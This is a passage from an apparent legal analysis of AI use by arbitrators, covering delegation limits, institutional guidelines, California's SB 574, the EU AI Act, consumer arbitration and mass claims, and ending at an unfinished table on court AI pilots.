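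## Where help ends and delegation begins

The judge who annulled the Quebec award found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority, but accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, researchers and translators. Delegation means handing over a judgment that the arbitrator was appointed to make. The roofer and the warehouse owner chose someone to decide who caused the leak and how much the owner still owes. That person can let others fetch, sort and type. Summaries and lists of issues are harder to classify, because they can determine the outcome before the arbitrator has thought about the dispute.

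### Secretaries and clerks

Arbitrators argued about how much of their work they could delegate long before they had AI. In large cases a tribunal often appoints a secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the file and may also do research and draft parts of the award. American judges get similar help from law clerks, who often write the first draft of an opinion.

Courts have been fairly tolerant of arbitrators' reliance on secretaries. In *P v Q* (2017), a tribunal chairman mistakenly sent one side's lawyers an email meant for his secretary, asking for a reaction to that side's letter. The judge in England's High Court held that asking for a secretary's view does not in itself show that an arbitrator has failed to decide personally, though he thought it better not to ask about the substance. Russia made a more serious complaint after a tribunal ordered it in 2014 to pay about $50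 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A linguist concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written most of the key chapters. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this ground in 2020, because arbitrators may let an assistant draft if they make the decisions and adopt the text as their own.

On that reasoning, an arbitrator who signs a draft written by software has not necessarily delegated anything. But parties usually know who a human secretary is and can object to a conflict of interest. Secretaries are also too expensive for a $20,000 dispute, whereas software can produce drafts in every small case. The arbitrator in such a case earns a low fixed fee and has the least time to check the draft.

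### Five tasks

Suppose the roofer's foreman found the puncture and sent a message in Spanish, "ya estaba roto", meaning "it was already broken". If the software drops "already", the arbitrator loses evidence against the air-conditioning crew. That error could cost the roofer $6,000, but using software to translate isn't delegation, because a translator does not decide whom to believe. Both sides can read the translation and correct it.

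Using software to summarise the record is riskier, because every summary leaves things out and choosing what matters is part of judging. If the summary omits the roofer's phone call to the owner, the arbitrator may never ask whether the owner knew about the puncture in time. A summary is a help when the arbitrator uses it to find material in the file, but an arbitrator who reads nothing else has delegated the choice of evidence to the software.

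A list of issues can be just as decisive. If the only question is whether the roofer gave written notice within seven days, the answer is no and the roofer loses. The roofer might win if the list also includes the question of whether the owner gave up the right to written notice by acting on the phone call. A party would notice immediately if that question were missing, so showing both sides the list removes most of the danger.

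Proposing an amount can involve two different jobs, calculation and judgment. Interest at 8% on $14,000 for 200 days is $613.70, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Deciding whether $6,000 is a reasonable price for the repair requires weighing evidence, and an arbitrator who sees the software's figure first may find it hard to settle on a very different one. Many of the arbitration users who told the Queen Mary researchers that AI could properly calculate damages may have been thinking of the first job, calculation.

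When an arbitrator uses software to write the reasons for an award, the order of work matters most. If the arbitrator has already decided that the owner knew in time, and tells the software to explain this using three named exhibits, the software is doing a secretary's job. If the software produces the outcome and the reasons together and the arbitrator finds them convincing, the arbitrator may have only reviewed the decision instead of making it.

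A workable test is whether the arbitrator has reached an answer on each contested point from the case file and could defend it without the AI's draft. Under this test, two arbitrators could use the same tool for the same task and only one of them would have delegated the decision. The test is hard to write into a rule because it depends on the arbitrator's private reasoning.

### What the guidelines ask for

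The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, has tried to separate help from delegation by task. Its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), updated that September, lets arbitrators use AI to process information more accurately and efficiently. It advises them not to delegate legal analysis, research, the interpretation of facts and law, or the application of law to facts if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Read literally, that condition covers almost all such work, because its purpose is to inform decisions. The next paragraph of the guideline is more practical, telling arbitrators to do their own research and use AI's output as support.

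The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a non-profit that promotes arbitration for technology disputes, published its guidelines in 2024. They forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate or to let AI replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. This rule is closer to the test above because it depends on what the arbitrator does, not on what the task is called.

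The *SCC Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm in October 2024, also rules out delegating the decision. It concentrates on disclosure, and encourages tribunals to tell the parties about any AI they use to research or interpret the facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts.

None of the three gives a separate ruling on all five tasks, so the table shows how their general wording most naturally applies:

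| Task | Ciarb | SVAMC | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a document | Acceptable after consulting the parties | Acceptable | Acceptable, with no specific call to disclose |
| Summarising the record | Acceptable as an aid, doubtful as a substitute for the file | Acceptable if the arbitrator still analyses the evidence | Disclose if it involves interpreting facts |
| Listing the issues | Doubtful, because it can influence the decision | Acceptable if the arbitrator checks the list against the file | Disclose |
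| Proposing an amount | Arithmetic acceptable, valuation best avoided | The arbitrator must value the loss independently | Disclose a valuation |
| Drafting the reasons | Best avoided unless the arbitrator has already done the analysis | Acceptable only if the analysis is the arbitrator's own | Disclose, and review the draft |

The AAA is more enthusiastic. Its March 2025 guidance encourages arbitrators to embrace AI while meeting their professional obligations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Bloomberg Government adds that arbitrators must use independent judgment, check the output against trusted sources and disclose their tools to the parties. Arbitrators who meet all three conditions could presumably use AI for any of the five tasks, including a first draft of the reasons.

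The guidelines differ more on disclosure than on delegation. SVAMC does not generally require arbitrators to disclose AI use, but they must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. Ciarb encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about any AI tool and to give it up if the parties disagree about it, which in effect gives either side a veto. In the roof dispute, the owner is holding $20,000 and may be in no hurry, so he could object to a tool just because it would save time.

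Ciarb's longer template for a procedural order is even slower. It covers "high risk" uses, which include anything that might introduce a non-human influence on the award. The parties get 14 days to comment and may ask for a hearing, after which the tribunal has another 14 days to confirm its plan. Even without the wait for a hearing, those 28 days are twice the time the AAA's fast track gives an arbitrator to issue the award. The template does let the tribunal list exempt uses, and a sensible arbitrator in a small case would exempt many.

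Arbitral bodies largely agree on who is responsible for an award. Ciarb and SVAMC both make the arbitrator answerable for every aspect of it, whatever software contributed. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre also warns against delegating decisions but leaves transparency to the arbitrators' discretion, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). CAM-CCBC, a leading Brazilian institution, requires decisions to be personal and non-transferable, according to Chambers' *CAM-CCBC issues guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in arbitration*.

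None of this guidance is law. The Ciarb and SVAMC texts are binding only if the parties agree to them or the tribunal adopts them in an order. An institution's guidance has more practical force, since an arbitrator who ignores it may not get another appointment. But a losing party cannot have an award set aside merely because the arbitrator departed from a guideline that nobody had adopted.

### California turns a guideline into a statute

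California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574, now chapter 858 of that year's statutes. Most of it concerns lawyers, but it also adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure, which bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information outside the record without telling the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Both rules closely follow the wording of the SVAMC guidelines.

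The disclosure rule clearly applies when AI supplies new information. If the arbitrator asks a chatbot how long roof sealant normally lasts and wants to use the answer, the arbitrator must tell both sides first. But an AI summary of the parties' own exhibits is also new text outside the record, so a strict judge could require disclosure of that too. A narrower reading that exempts such summaries seems better, because the rule is meant to let parties answer material they have not seen, and they have seen their own exhibits.

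The law applies from 1 January 2027, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Section 1282.1 has no starting date of its own and does not mention pending cases, so an arbitrator who heard a case in November 2026 and writes the award in January 2027 would be wise to comply.

The statute also provides no penalty for an arbitrator who delegates, although a court can fine a lawyer who files unverified citations. Arbitrators are generally immune from lawsuits over their decisions, so the loser's main remedy would be to ask a court to vacate the award. California's grounds for vacating an award include misconduct that substantially harmed a party's rights and a finding that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. The loser could argue that an arbitrator who does what the statute forbids has exceeded those powers. That argument is better than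 the ones available to John LaPaglia in his challenge to the Valve award, but even with it he would have needed proof that the arbitrator used AI to decide.

The same law changes a voluntary programme under which the State Bar will certify arbitration and mediation providers. The State Bar, or a professional organisation it approves, will investigate complaints that a certified provider broke ethical standards, and the State Bar can revoke certification. It can also demand records, but only for mediations in which at least one party has no lawyer, so an investigator could not use this power to obtain an arbitrator's chat logs.

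Judges face lighter disclosure rules than lawyers, who must disclose AI use for every document they submit to a court. The June 2026 version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone helping to research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. By 1 July, the Assembly's privacy committee had reported an agreement to drop that duty and have the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, revisit its existing AI standard every two years. The enacted version requires the council to revisit the standard but sets no two-year cycle. The standard only tells judges to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public.

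California complicates the claim that arbitration is the easier place to experiment. The Los Angeles court is already testing an AI clerk for judges, while the state's arbitrators, whose procedure is supposed to be freer, now face a statutory ban on delegation. Parties may be able to change a procedure without waiting for the legislature, but the legislature can still reverse the change.

### Can the AI Arbitrator be used in California?

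Under early drafts of California's Senate Bill 574, California-based cases would have been unable to use the AAA's tool, according to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026). The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* also expected the bill, as drafted then, to make the tool "virtually unusable". The AAA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

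They were reading the January version, which was longer and also prohibited arbitrators from delegating any task to AI if its use could influence a procedural or substantive decision, much as Ciarb advises. That clause would have ruled out the AI Arbitrator, which is designed to influence the decision. Legislators removed the clause before final passage, along with the ban on letting AI replace an arbitrator's independent analysis.

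How much the removal matters is debatable. The privacy committee had described the extra clauses as synonyms for "delegate", which suggests that legislators were only removing redundant wording. But a rule against any task that could influence a decision is wider than a rule against delegating the decision. A court could reasonably infer from the deletion that arbitrators may use tools that influence their decisions, as long as they still make the decisions themselves.

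The AAA's rules call the AI's draft a "preliminary decision", which makes the AAA's case harder. A lawyer attacking an award would say that a preliminary decision is surely "part" of a decision-making process. The AAA could reply that the human arbitrator can rewrite every line and so has not delegated anything. It could also argue that the parties assigned the first draft to the software before the arbitrator was appointed, so the arbitrator did not delegate it.

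The law's treatment of lawyers gives the AAA some support. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI, but Carolino reports that the law firm Holland & Knight thinks they can still use it to research, draft and evaluate documents if they remain responsible for the legal judgment. In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), Farella Braun + Martel likewise expects that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. If "delegate" means the same thing for arbitrators, a human who really reviews a draft is complying. However, the section on lawyers expressly mentions AI that assists them, and it does not contain the words "any part".

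Section 1282.1 has no exception for parties who agree to AI, and they may not be able to waive it. Californians can generally waive a legal protection that exists only for their own benefit, but not one that serves a public purpose, and the section could be either kind.

The AI Arbitrator is probably lawful in California when the human arbitrator reads the submissions, forms a view on each contested point and then corrects the draft. It is probably unlawful when the arbitrator reads only the draft. The AAA could make the fuller review much easier to prove by having arbitrators record a short provisional view before they see the software's analysis. That would take perhaps an hour in a case like the roof dispute, and would reduce the saving.

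The statute is less clear about software that decides a case alone. It bars "an arbitrator" from delegating to AI, but if the contract names Arbitrus.ai itself as the arbitrator, no human has delegated anything. A court could still refuse to enforce the award on the ground that an arbitrator must be a person, but it would have to find that rule outside the statute.

### Whether federal law overrides the ban

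The FAA overrides state laws that obstruct arbitration agreements. In January 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis dismissed this risk to the bill in one sentence, reasoning that it "should not run afoul of the FAA" because it only provided guidelines for using AI and did not affect the arbitration of claims. That reasoning is too quick, because the bill's prohibition is binding and the Supreme Court's *Concepcion* decision struck down a state rule that left claims open to arbitration but changed how the arbitration would work.

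Horton told Bloomberg Government that a ban on all use of AI might conflict with federal law by interfering with arbitration's "fundamental attributes". Section 1282.1 is narrower because it lets arbitrators use AI for anything short of delegating the decision. It is also hard to see why an arbitrator's freedom to hand the decision to someone else would be a fundamental attribute of arbitration.

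California's courts have recently defended the state's power to regulate arbitration. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court upheld a law under which a company can lose the right to arbitrate if it does not pay its arbitration fees on time, though the court read the law as excusing lateness that was not wilful. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the US Supreme Court accepted that parties may choose a state's arbitration procedure even where it differs from the federal one, so two companies that chose California's arbitration law would have trouble objecting to section 1282.1.

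The strength of the federal argument against the ban depends largely on what the parties agreed. If they appointed a human arbitrator and said nothing about AI, the ban helps them get what they bargained for, and the FAA gives a court little reason to object. If both expressly chose the AI Arbitrator, the state would be forbidding a procedure that both businesses wanted. The federal argument is strongest in that case, and Horton's theory of the FAA would not defeat it, because a human still makes the award. But the more that human decides, the less likely the arrangement is to break California's law. Most businesses could avoid this dispute by agreeing to a seat in Nevada and arbitrating under Nevada law.

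### The European Union regulates the tool

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Point 8 of its Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, limits that coverage to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. Arbitration qualifies because courts enforce the award.

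Clifford Chance's *How does guidance from arbitral institutions help navigate the challenges* (2024) points to another passage in the recitals, under which AI may support a judge's decision-making but not replace it. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties themselves. The Act therefore strongly suggests that AI should not make awards alone, but does not expressly ban such awards.

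The Act sorts the five tasks differently from the guidelines. Translation is likely to fall outside the high-risk category because it is a narrow procedural task. Indexing or summarising exhibits may also fall outside it as preparatory work, though this is less certain if the summary evaluates the evidence. A tool that proposes damages or drafts the legal reasoning would normally be high-risk.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, make it log events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires suppliers to help these overseers stay aware of automation bias. An institution or arbitrator using the system professionally must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to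 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's legislators then settled on 2 December 2027. Until then, an arbitrator in Milan mainly has to consider the guidelines and the ordinary law of arbitration.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly. Their makers do not usually offer them for deciding legal disputes, so they are not high-risk when bought. But under the Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose is treated as its supplier. On a strict reading, an arbitrator who regularly asks a chatbot to apply the law to the evidence could take on duties written for software companies. Regulators are unlikely to pursue a sole practitioner over one award, but institutions that give their arbitrators such tools should take the possibility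 seriously.

### Forbidding what nobody can see

A sceptic might say that rules against delegation are pointless because an arbitrator who checks the citations can easily hide a breach. California's law gives the loser no access to the arbitrator's chats with the software. A ban could also reduce disclosure without reducing delegation, because an arbitrator who admits that AI drafted the reasons gives the loser an argument to use in court, while one who keeps quiet is almost certainly safe.

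A clear rule on how arbitrators may use AI can be useful even if parties can rarely check whether it is followed. Arbitration already depends on duties of this kind. An arbitrator must not privately ask a friend how to rule, and must consider the evidence before ruling on it, though no one watches them work. Most arbitrators obey such rules because they take the job seriously and depend on their reputations for work. Many are unsure what they may do with AI, so a clear rule helps them even without a penalty.

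A rule also matters when evidence of delegation does turn up, perhaps because a co-arbitrator objects or someone forwards the wrong file, much as the chairman in *P v Q* sent an email by mistake. Without a rule, the parties would first have to argue about whether delegating to AI was wrong.

The sceptic is right, however, that arbitrators have an incentive to keep quiet, and the phrase "any part" strengthens it. An arbitrator who is not sure whether an AI list of issues counts as part of the decision has good reason not to mention it. A rule that expressly allowed translation, indexing and first summaries, and required disclosure of any use beyond these, would give honest arbitrators less reason to hide their use of AI.

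Institutions that supply the AI tool can do more than legislatures about detection. The AAA's system could record when the arbitrator opened each exhibit, what the draft proposed and what the arbitrator changed. An arbitrator who opened none of the 40 photographs in the roof dispute could hardly claim to have weighed them, though opening them would not prove that the arbitrator had. The AAA could protect the secrecy of the arbitrator's deliberations by keeping the log sealed unless a court asked for it. The log would not show whether an arbitrator used a private chatbot instead, but arbitrators would have less reason to use one if the approved tool were good.

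## Consumers, employees and the institutions that sell arbitration

The roofer and the warehouse owner both run businesses, and either could refuse to use the AI Arbitrator. A customer who clicks "I agree" on an online contract has no such choice, and neither do most new employees. The case for trying AI in arbitration depends heavily on consent, and these people's consent means much less than that of two companies.

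### What a customer agrees to

Suppose an internet company charges a customer $180 for a router that she says she posted back. She has a post office receipt, but the company's warehouse has no record of the parcel. Her contract, which she accepted online two years earlier, sends every dispute to an AI system that decides from documents alone.

If the company had instead offered her that system after the dispute arose, with a human arbitrator as the alternative, her agreement would mean a good deal. She would know the sum at stake and the evidence on each side, and could choose between a decision from the software next week and one from a person in several months. Such agreement could justify even a decision by AI alone. The company would still have an advantage, because after 5,000 router disputes it would know how often the software ruled for customers.

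Two businesses that agree to AI arbitration in advance know less about what they are accepting than those that agree once a dispute has arisen. But they can get advice, bargain over the clause and limit it to, say, unpaid invoices under $50,000. That justifies a lot of experimentation between companies of similar bargaining power, but less when a national builder tells a roofer to sign its standard subcontract.

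The customer's click is almost no evidence of whether she prefers a software arbitrator to a human one. She probably did not read the clause and could not have changed it. Switching companies might not have helped either. Horton cites a study that found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81% of Fortune 100 companies, and an estimate that such clauses cover 60 million non-union workers.

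Defenders of arbitration clauses reply that consumers get something in return, because a company that spends less on disputes can charge less. But the saving per customer is tiny. If a company has a million customers and 100 arbitrations a year, and AI saves it $1,000 on each arbitration, it saves ten cents per customer a year. With so little at stake for each customer, it makes sense that hardly anyone reads the clause.

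Broyde and Mei's argument from the choices of informed adults therefore doesn't apply to this customer. If the AI procedure is fair to her, it must be fair for some reason other than her agreement.

### Why courts enforce the clause anyway

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts treated most bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unconscionable, since few people would pursue such a sum alone. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule.

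In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court reached the same result for employees, again by five votes to four. It accepted that the policy might be debatable but considered the law clear. One of the employers was the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In *Arbitration Nation*, Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) describe a related lawsuit in which an employee had lost about $1,867 in overtime and would have had to spend about $200,000 to prove it. In 2017, a federal agency tried to ban class-action waivers in financial contracts, but the Senate voted to repeal the ban that October.

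A court can still refuse to enforce an unconscionable arbitration clause if it applies the same standard it uses for other contracts. Judges usually ask whether the weaker side had a real choice and whether the terms are unreasonably one-sided. The internet company would risk having its clause thrown out if the clause let it pick the software, buy private forecasts and switch models during a case. At a hearing about refunds for a cancelled festival, a Ninth Circuit judge said she was disturbed to find a "blatantly unlawful provision" in the ticket seller's terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judge Pans Live Nation's 'Unlawful' Arbitration Terms*.

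An arbitration clause that named a well-run AI procedure would be harder to challenge as unconscionable. But if Horton is right about the Federal Arbitration Act, federal law would not require courts to enforce the clause when AI decides alone.

Arbitral institutions add protections of their own. The AAA reviews the clauses that companies submit to its consumer registry and requires them to meet the minimum standards in its Consumer Due Process Protocol. Its 2025 consumer rules also give consumers several ways to avoid arbitration and bring an individual or class case in court, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Using the AAA's Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. These protections are useful, but the AAA can change them, and a company that dislikes them can name another institution in its next contract.

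### Companies that arbitrate often

An internet company may face hundreds of arbitrations, while its customer will probably face one in her life. Researchers call such a company a repeat player and have long asked whether it wins more often as a result.

Amsler (1997), in *Employment Arbitration*, made an early attempt to measure this. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, used a larger sample from the AAA. Horton and Chandrasekher (2015), in *After the Revolution*, turned to consumers, and their 2019 study covered four arbitration providers. All four studies found some advantage for repeat players:

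| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsler | 270 commercial and employment awards, 1993–1994 | Employees did worse against repeat employers |
| Colvin | 1,213 AAA employment cases, 2003–2007 | Employees won less often, and won less money, against repeat employers |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | About 5,000 AAA consumer cases, 2009–2013 | Repeat companies had an advantage |
| Chandrasekher and Horton | 40,775 consumer, employment and injury cases, 2010–2016 | Repeat companies had an advantage in several types of case |

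In the AAA's consumer cases, the 2019 study reports the effect for companies in the second-highest frequency band but not for those that arbitrated most often. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New empirical study of AAA arbitrations is a study in contradictions* (2015) objected that earlier researchers, including the federal consumer finance agency, had not found the effect.

The most worrying explanation is that arbitrators favour companies that might hire them again. But frequent users may simply know the procedure and the arbitrators better. Large companies may keep better records and hire better lawyers, which would help them in court too. Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect* describes a later paper by Chandrasekher and Horton on whether the advantage comes from experience in arbitration or from such characteristics.

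Settlement could produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose arbitrators decide every case correctly, and two groups of companies each face 100 claims, of which 50 are good. Companies new to arbitration fight them all, so claimants win 50%. The repeat players recognise and settle 40 of the good claims. They fight the other 60, of which only ten are good, so claimants win 17% of those.

In the AAA's employment cases, the most frequent employers won more than employers that appeared once, even though they were 10.3 percentage points less likely to settle. If settlement fully explained repeat players' advantage, they should settle more often than other companies, so this is good but not conclusive evidence against that explanation for this group. Chandrasekher and Horton counted every case that ended before an award as settled, including those that claimants may have abandoned. Their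 count also doesn't show whether the companies settled the cases they were likely to lose.

Lawyers made an even bigger difference. In the AAA's consumer cases, people without a lawyer won 29% of the time, compared with 47% for those whose law firm appeared only once in the data. In employment cases, people without a lawyer won only 10% of the time at the AAA and at JAMS, another large provider. Some of them probably had no lawyer because their claims were too weak to attract one.

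Comparisons with courts are less reliable because different disputes go to each forum and different ones settle. Consumers won 33% of AAA awards, while plaintiffs win 55–60% of civil trials in state courts, excluding employment cases. The same problem affects a comparison funded by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (2022), a business group. In *Evaluating Employment Arbitration*, Estreicher, Heise and Sherwyn called for better research on both win rates and repeat players.

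### How AI could change the advantage

AI could remove the most worrying cause of the repeat-player effect, which is a human arbitrator's hope that the internet company will appoint them again. It could also narrow the gap in advocacy, because a customer with a chatbot can now write a clear statement, cite the right clause and attach the receipt, which many people did not manage alone.

However, software has an owner, who may want the company's business. A small change to the software's instructions could bias every case it decides in the company's favour. The company also has enough disputes to learn which arguments work on the software. It could try ten versions of its standard defence on 500 customers each and keep the best one.

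Software trained on past awards could become biased even if the arbitrators who wrote them were not. In the settlement example, claimants won only 17% of the awards against repeat players because those companies had already paid most of the good claims. The software might treat a familiar company name as evidence that the customer is wrong. If the company later stopped settling good claims, the software could still count its name against customers.

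Developers could reduce this danger by removing company names from the awards and from new cases. They could also run the same file twice, once with the name of a frequent user and once with an invented name, and check whether the result changed. This test would be expensive to run on human arbitrators, who might also guess its purpose.

### The institution's own interests

The AAA is a not-for-profit organisation, but it still needs companies to name it in their contracts. Most of its consumer work comes from the companies that drafted the arbitration clauses. It also writes the rules, appoints the arbitrators, sells the AI tool and holds the archive of awards the tool is based on.

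With AI, this conflict can affect the decision more directly. When a human arbitrator writes the award, an independent person with a separate reputation stands between the institution's finances and the result. If the institution's software writes the first draft, the institution helps shape the reasoning. The American Arbitration Association says its AI Governance Committee supports accountability, but the committee is part of the organisation that sells the product.

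In an Arizona lawsuit in May 2025, a consumer, Stephanie Stephens, accused the AAA of illegally monopolising consumer arbitration by charging businesses cut-rate fees and tightly capping arbitrators' pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Hit With Antitrust Claims* (2025). Public Citizen's *Consumers' antitrust and unfair competition suit against AAA to go ahead* reports that she and three other consumers also allege that the AAA attracts companies with rules and results that favour them.

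In spring 2026 the judge let the case continue because the consumers had adequately alleged monopoly power, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. In November the AAA again asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

The AAA has reasons to be fair. Courts may refuse to send people to a plainly biased institution, and the AAA could lose its business after a scandal, as happened to the National Arbitration Forum with debt collection. These pressures work best against bias that outsiders can see, and a slight bias in an AI draft would be hard to notice.

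### Thousands of claims at once

Companies used arbitration clauses to stop class actions, and some lawyers responded by filing the individual claims all at once. The AAA calls this mass arbitration when at least 25 consumers or employees bring similar claims against the same company and their lawyers coordinate. One firm filed 1,354 employment cases against the department store Macy's on a single day in 2013, and the practice began to grow quickly around 2019.

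The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* counts about 280,000 individual claims in mass arbitrations in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025. The number of mass arbitrations barely changed, from 92 to 88, but one very large filing can dominate a year's total claims. A "process arbitrator" first decides shared questions, such as which version of the contract applies. Other arbitrators then decide the claims one by one, unless the parties settle.

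Of the 6,360 consumer cases that closed in the later stage in 2025, 72% settled and fewer than 1% ended in an award. The AAA suggests that some parties may settle to avoid the cost of appointing arbitrators. Under its fee schedule, no consumer in a mass arbitration pays more than $200, so the company bears most of that cost.

This gives the claimants' lawyers leverage that has little to do with the merits. Suppose 10,000 customers each claim $100 and have an even chance of winning, so each claim is worth $50 on average. The median arbitrator's fee in the AAA's consumer awards between 2010 and 2016 was $1,059. If the company has to pay that for every case, fighting a claim costs it $1,109 on average before its own lawyers' fees, and it would save money by settling for anything less. For all 10,000 claims, the arbitrators' fees alone come to $10.6 million.

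If software could decide each claim for $20, the company's expected cost of fighting would fall to $70. Horton therefore sees mass arbitration as a strong reason for companies and institutions to automate. He adds that older prediction tools worked best on simple, repetitive matters, such as debt collection and disputes over whether an employer had wrongly classed workers as contractors. Mass claims are often repetitive too.

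Whether customers would benefit depends on why the cases settle. If lawyers use fees to extract money for worthless claims, cheap decisions would stop them. But if a company takes thousands of valid $100 claims seriously only because of the fees, AI would remove the pressure that replaced the class action. Customers would then depend heavily on the software's accuracy, since one mistake about a shared clause could defeat all 10,000 claims.

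### A cheap decision or none

The best argument for AI in consumer cases is that most people with small claims now get no decision. The American Association for Justice (2019), which represents trial lawyers and opposes forced arbitration, estimates that Americans are subject to more than 800 million arbitration clauses. The AAA and JAMS recorded only about 30,000 consumer arbitrations in the five years to 2018. That is about one case a year for every 130,000 clauses, which is remarkably few even though most contracts never lead to a dispute.

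Suppose the internet company wrongly charges 1,000 customers $180 each for routers they returned. If five of them go to a human arbitrator and all win, they recover $900 of the $180,000. If 300 of them use a free AI procedure that decides 85% of their cases correctly, 255 people recover a total of $45,900. The 45 who wrongly lose have a fair complaint, but most of them would never have brought a claim without the free procedure.

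But low fees alone may not attract those 300 people. Chandrasekher and Horton found that most consumers whose AAA cases reached an award paid nothing towards the arbitrator, yet few people filed without a lawyer. After *Concepcion*, consumer claims filed without a lawyer fell from 62 to 55 a month, and employment claims fell from 36 to 23. Many people do not know they can file, or think $180 is not worth an evening of paperwork. AI would improve access mainly if it made filing nearly effortless.

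The argument also assumes that class actions remain banned. A class action might repay all 1,000 customers, minus the lawyers' share, without each of them having to file. A company that banned class actions in its contract cannot easily defend the use of AI by saying that its customers have no other remedy. Customers could also go to small claims court, where plaintiffs won 85–89% of cases in studies cited by Chandrasekher and Horton.

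Where customers would otherwise get no decision, AI arbitration may be better than nothing. That justifies offering it to them but not imposing it, because they should be willing to choose it once they have a dispute.

### Safeguards for people who did not bargain

The AAA told Bloomberg Government that it expects to extend its AI Arbitrator to consumers and employees. If it does, small consumer claims would be an obvious first step. The AAA's consumer rules already include a documents-only procedure with a $25,000 threshold, according to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025).

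Employment cases vary more. Software could calculate unpaid overtime from time sheets, but a discrimination claim may depend on whether a manager is lying. Lawyers for workers already think employment arbitration favours employers, and Bloomberg Government reports that AI adds to their concern.

For consumers and employees, three safeguards deserve comparison:

| Safeguard | What it does for the router customer | Main weakness |
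|---|---|---|
| Choice after the dispute arises | Lets her refuse the AI | If the company must also agree, it can refuse when she has a good case |
| Right to a human decision | Gives her a way out if the software misreads her receipt | The human may simply approve the AI's draft |
| Outside oversight | Could reveal that the software favours frequent users | Comes too late for her own case |

If the AAA kept its opt-in rule when it extended the tool to consumers, it would have to decide whether a clause in a standard form counts as opting in. Such a clause should not count, because the rule would then give customers no more choice than before.

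A better rule would bind only the company in advance. The company would promise in its contract to accept the AI procedure if a customer asked for it after a dispute arose. It could not then refuse the procedure just because it expected to lose. The company might object that customers would choose whichever method suited them, but it could account for that when drafting the contract. It would also still save money whenever a customer chose AI.

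Customers could have the right to a human arbitrator after the AI's decision. A customer would get the AI's decision within days and could ask for a human if she lost. To avoid automation bias, the human should read the file before seeing the AI's decision. The company could still save money. If 20 out of 100 customers asked for a human at $1,059 each, it would pay $21,180 in arbitrators' fees, compared with $105,900 if humans decided every case.

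Neither right would expose a slight bias that customers don't notice, nor would California's public reports on consumer arbitrations. A regulator or an independent auditor would need access to both the files and the software, and the power to rerun cases with the company's name changed. The institution should pay for the audit but have no say in choosing the auditor. Otherwise the auditor would depend on the institution for future work, much as an arbitrator may depend on a company that arbitrates often.

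## Whether lessons from arbitration carry over to courts

Several courts have been trying AI for about as long as the AAA has, and the cases the AAA chose for its AI Arbitrator are unlike most of what courts do. Both facts weaken the fifth premise of the argument, which is that courts could build on the result if independent auditors found that the tool decided small building disputes as accurately as people do. The premise depends on arbitration going first and resembling court closely enough for the result to hold there.

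### Courts that did not wait

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges, in February 2026, three months after the AI Arbitrator's launch. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026), six judges and their research attorneys mainly use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge shows the parties before a hearing so they can argue against it. Helping to draft one is level 4 use, the same level as the AI Arbitrator.

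In neighbouring Riverside County, seven of the court's attorneys have access to the tool. They use it mainly for research memos in civil and probate cases, not to draft tentative rulings. A memo that only collects the law is level 2, and one that analyses how the law applies to the case is level 3.

Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, said that courts in ten states already used the tool, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). He sells the tool, but one of his examples is the Michigan Supreme Court, which started using it in the summer of 2025, a few months before the AAA launched the AI Arbitrator.

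The Superior Court of Québec approved its own pilot that autumn. About 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments in a closed test environment, but not for deliberating or deciding, as Millán (2025) reported in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*.

| Court | What judges or staff use AI for | Level |
|---|---|---|
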